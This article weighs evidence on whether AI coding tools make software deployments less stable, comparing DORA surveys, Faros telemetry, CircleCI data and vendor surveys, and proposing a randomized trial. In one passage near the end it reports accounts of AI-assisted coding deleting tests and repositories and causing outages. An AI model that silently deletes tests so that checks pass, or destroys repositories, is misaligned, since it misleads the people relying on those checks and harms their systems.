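In DORA's 2025 survey, people with higher AI adoption reported that their teams delivered more changes and did so faster, but that their deployments were less stable. Of the ten outcomes studied, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI adoption than instability was. The 2024 survey had linked AI to lower throughput and higher instability, so only the link with throughput had improved by 2025.

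Harvey and DeBellis (2025) argue in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that a larger volume of changes leads to instability if a company lacks strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. For example, if the shop runs its full test suite only at night and an agent triples the number of changes, many more changes pile up before anyone learns that one from that morning broke refunds.

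Both of DORA's measures are rates, so volume alone can't explain the result; a larger share of deployments has to fail. That could happen because overloaded reviewers and slow tests let more faults through, or because AI-written changes are wrong more often. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and DORA presents its own explanation as a hypothesis.

The survey gives some support to the overload explanation, since 59% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their code and only 10% said that it had made it worse. But Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers can be poor judges of correctness.

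DORA found no evidence that instability worsened product performance and burnout any less where AI adoption was high. It was testing the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less if AI also helps teams repair failures quickly.

Business software may be especially prone to slow feedback. In a foreword to DORA's report, the researcher Gene Kim describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems became 20% to 30% more productive with AI. Teams whose work depended closely on the company's ERP systems gained little or nothing. Adidas measured productivity, not failures, but DORA blames instability on the same slow feedback that held those teams back.

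### DORA's 2026 figure is an assumption

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a calculator for the financial return on AI tools. It estimates the yearly cost of failed deployments like this:

cost = deployments × change failure rate × hours to recover × cost per hour

In DORA's example, a company makes 50 deployments a year before it adopts AI and 56 afterwards. The change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, each recovery takes four hours and an hour of downtime costs $100,000:

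- Before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- After: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

The extra cost is $344,000, far less than the $11 million of staff time the example company saves. If the failure rate had stayed at 5%, the six additional deployments would still have added $120,000. To keep the total at $1 million, the company would have to cut its failure rate to about 4.5% or its recovery time to about three hours.

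DORA assumed, rather than measured, the increase from 5% to 6%. It chose these numbers to illustrate the calculation and tells companies to replace them with their own. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) also describes the increase as assumed.

Some accounts wrongly attribute much more alarming results to DORA. 7ynk3r's *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* says DORA's 2026 report found a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Neither figure appears in that report. Both come from a company called Faros, which also published the first in an article titled *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, and that title may have caused the confusion.

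### What Faros measured

Faros sells software that tracks engineering work and spending on AI. For Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, it analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
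| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

These figures come from companies' own systems, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. But Faros had no comparison group. AI use grew over the two years, so the quarters when a team used AI most were probably among its latest. If the company also gained customers or started to log incidents more carefully during that time, the comparison would attribute any resulting rise in recorded incidents to AI. Faros, which sells a remedy for the problems it describes, also left out measures that had no statistically significant relationship with AI use.

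AI agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figures describe developers who use AI tools and provide little evidence about agents that work alone.

According to Faros' report, the last row means that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects this, saying that the figure is a ratio, not a probability. One pull request can lead to several incidents, and some incidents are unrelated to the latest change.

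### Why the two incident figures don't fit together

If both incident figures cover the same teams taken as a whole, they are hard to reconcile with Faros's finding that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. Incidents grew to 1.579 times their earlier number, and incidents per pull request grew to 3.427 times. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests fell by 54%, since 1.579/3.427 is 0.46.

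Faros doesn't explain the discrepancy, but its method suggests a likely cause. It calculated a percentage change for each team, and an average of such changes can be misleading when the measure is a ratio. Here is an invented example with two teams:

| | Team A | Team B | Average of the two changes | Both teams combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 → 10 (0%) | 10 → 20 (+100%) | +50% | 20 → 30 (+50%) |
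| Pull requests | 100 → 200 (+100%) | 100 → 20 (−80%) | +10% | 200 → 220 (+10%) |
| Incidents per pull request | 0.10 → 0.05 (−50%) | 0.10 → 1.00 (+900%) | +425% | 0.10 → 0.136 (+36%) |

Team B merged far fewer pull requests, so its incidents per pull request rose sharply and dominated the average. The two teams together had only 36% more incidents per pull request. Faros' measures may also cover different sets of teams, because Faros reported any measure for which it had data from at least six companies.

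A rough check against Faros' other figures makes an increase of about a third in incidents per pull request more believable than a tripling. If the number of developers stayed the same, 57.9% more incidents and 16.2% more merged pull requests would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request. The same calculation for bugs gives a rise of 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros reported.

The pull requests were also 51.3% larger, so incidents per changed line would have fallen by about 10% and bugs per changed line by about 15%. These estimates are crude because they combine averages that may come from different teams, but they show that Faros' data can't establish that AI-assisted code is worse per line. Faros says it plans to examine whether the increase remains after adjusting for size.

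A lower incident rate per line of code doesn't help customers if they face 57.9% more incidents, but they may benefit from the additional work. Developers completed 66.2% more epics, Faros's term for large pieces of work that take several weeks, so incidents grew roughly in line with output.

### Are more changes reaching production?

DORA's explanation assumes that AI leads to more changes reaching users, but some newer data casts doubt on this. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies, and its report *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) draws on more than 28 million of these runs. It found that teams are writing much more code but that fewer changes reach production. Faros saw the same pattern in the tenth of its data that covers deployments, where teams made about 11% fewer deployments per week when their AI use was high than when it was low.

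CircleCI reports that most teams struggle to check and combine their changes and to recover from failures, while a small group ships faster and more reliably. CircleCI profits from demand for automated checks, and the consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the research. A failed workflow is also different from a production failure, because it may mean that a test stopped a faulty change before any customer saw it.

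*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the strongest study design. It uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a version of difference-in-differences, the method that He and colleagues used to study Cursor. Both AI assistants and AI agents made coding more productive, but output rose less than productivity.

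For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could mean that agents' code is worse, that reviewers have become stricter, or both. Either way, sending more changes back for revision would keep some faults from reaching customers. At the companies in Faros' data, by contrast, more pull requests skipped review entirely.

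### Surveys that link outages to AI

In October 2026, several outlets reported that AI-written code was causing outages at most large companies. Their source was a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells debugging tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the survey, conducted in July and August, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software.

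Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen serious defects, poorly optimised code or faults missed by tests reach production. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their engineers fully understood it.

The 81% is the share of companies that had at least one incident. Suppose each company made 100 deployments in six months, and each deployment independently had a chance *q* of causing an AI-linked incident. The share of companies with at least one would be 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which reaches 81% when *q* is about 1.6%. Large companies deploy often, so most would report an incident even if the tools rarely caused one.

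There is also no matching figure for code that people wrote without AI. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), from another vendor, reports that AI wrote more than half of all merged code. At that share, AI would be involved in about half of all faulty changes even if its code were as good as people's.

In the survey behind InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), engineering leaders gave their opinions about what had caused past incidents. The survey didn't measure whether failure rates had increased, so it can't support the headline. The answers are better evidence that many engineering leaders are worried, and that AI-linked failures reach production at companies with a lot to lose from them.

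Kim writes that he and the programmer Steve Yegge have seen AI-assisted coding end in outages and in deleted tests and code repositories. They blame engineering habits that had worked well at a slower pace. A silently deleted test is particularly dangerous for a company that relies on tests, because the remaining tests can all pass. Accounts like these can show how failures happen, but not how often they happen or how often people cause similar ones without AI.

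### Can good engineering practice keep failures down?

When a company doubles its number of code changes, its failure rate has to halve to keep the number of failures constant, so its practices may have to change. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls. The company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back faulty releases, and automated more maintenance.

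DORA and Faros disagree about how much such preparation helps. DORA says AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of badly run ones. Faros says teams with mature practices had the same rise in bugs and incidents as other teams. Faros attributes the disagreement to DORA's use of surveys, since developers may feel productive while problems build up unnoticed.

That criticism explains less than Faros suggests, because DORA's respondents did report more instability. Both groups associate AI use with more problems in production, but they disagree about which teams avoid them. CircleCI found a small group of teams that were both fast and reliable, which gives DORA's view some support. But those teams may have been better before they adopted AI, so their success doesn't show that AI made them more reliable, or that a struggling team could get the same result by copying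 their methods.

The evidence from other companies' rollouts is mostly about speed. At the travel company Booking.com, for example, developers who had learned to give their AI tools clearer instructions and better context submitted up to 30% more changes and were more satisfied with their jobs. Neither result shows whether production failures increased or decreased.

### Separating AI from everything else that changed

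Several things can change when a company adopts AI tools, and each can affect its failure figures:

| What changes | Possible effect on the figures | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | More incidents in total, even at the same rate | Deployments as well as incidents |
| Size of changes | More incidents per pull request, even at the same rate per line | Lines and files changed |
| Amount of review | More faults get through, whoever wrote the code | Who or what checked each change |
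| Reporting of incidents | More recorded incidents without more real ones | The rules for logging an incident, and when they changed |
| Growth of the business | More customers notice and report faults | Number of users and orders |
| Choice of teams | Keen or capable teams adopt first, and may differ in other ways | Failure rates before adoption |

The last three rows are ordinary confounders, and a fair comparison should remove their effects. The first three are harder to deal with because AI may cause them. If an agent writes larger changes and reviewers then skip them, the resulting outages are a consequence of using the agent.

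Whether to adjust for the size of changes and how they were reviewed therefore depends on the question. A company deciding whether to adopt an agent needs the total effect, including the effects of larger changes and hurried reviews. A company that already uses one may want to know whether agent-written code fails more often than human code of the same size with the same review. If it doesn't, smaller changes and better checks could solve much of the problem. Faros' figures are closer to the total effect, but its explanation, that the code was never ready for review, concerns the second company's question.

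### A trial that could answer the question

A company could address most of these difficulties by randomly assigning half of its teams to use AI tools and half to work without them, then comparing their failures. It may be too late to do this, because according to O'Reilly, METR found that the developers most enthusiastic about AI now refuse to work without it, so they can't serve in a comparison group.

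A company could let every team keep its agents but randomly choose which agent-written changes a person must review before release and which need only pass the automated tests. This would directly test whether automated tests can replace human review. To limit the risk, the company could begin with changes that are easy to reverse and exclude payments and payroll.

The trial would need to define an incident the same way for both groups, and the people investigating incidents should not know which group a change belonged to. It should measure downtime and severity as well as the number of failures. Someone who knows the business should recalculate a random sample of orders by hand, because otherwise a wrong discount would count as a success in both groups.

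A trial would have to be large because failures are fairly rare. It would need about 8,200 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level. A service with 50 deployments a year, like the one in DORA's example, would take more than 160 years to supply one group. It would average 2.5 failures a year at the 5% rate and 3 at the 6% rate, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

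Most companies therefore can't tell from their own incident counts whether AI has made their releases slightly riskier. A very large company could run the trial alone. Vendors such as Faros and CircleCI, which already collect data from many companies, could organise it across their customers.
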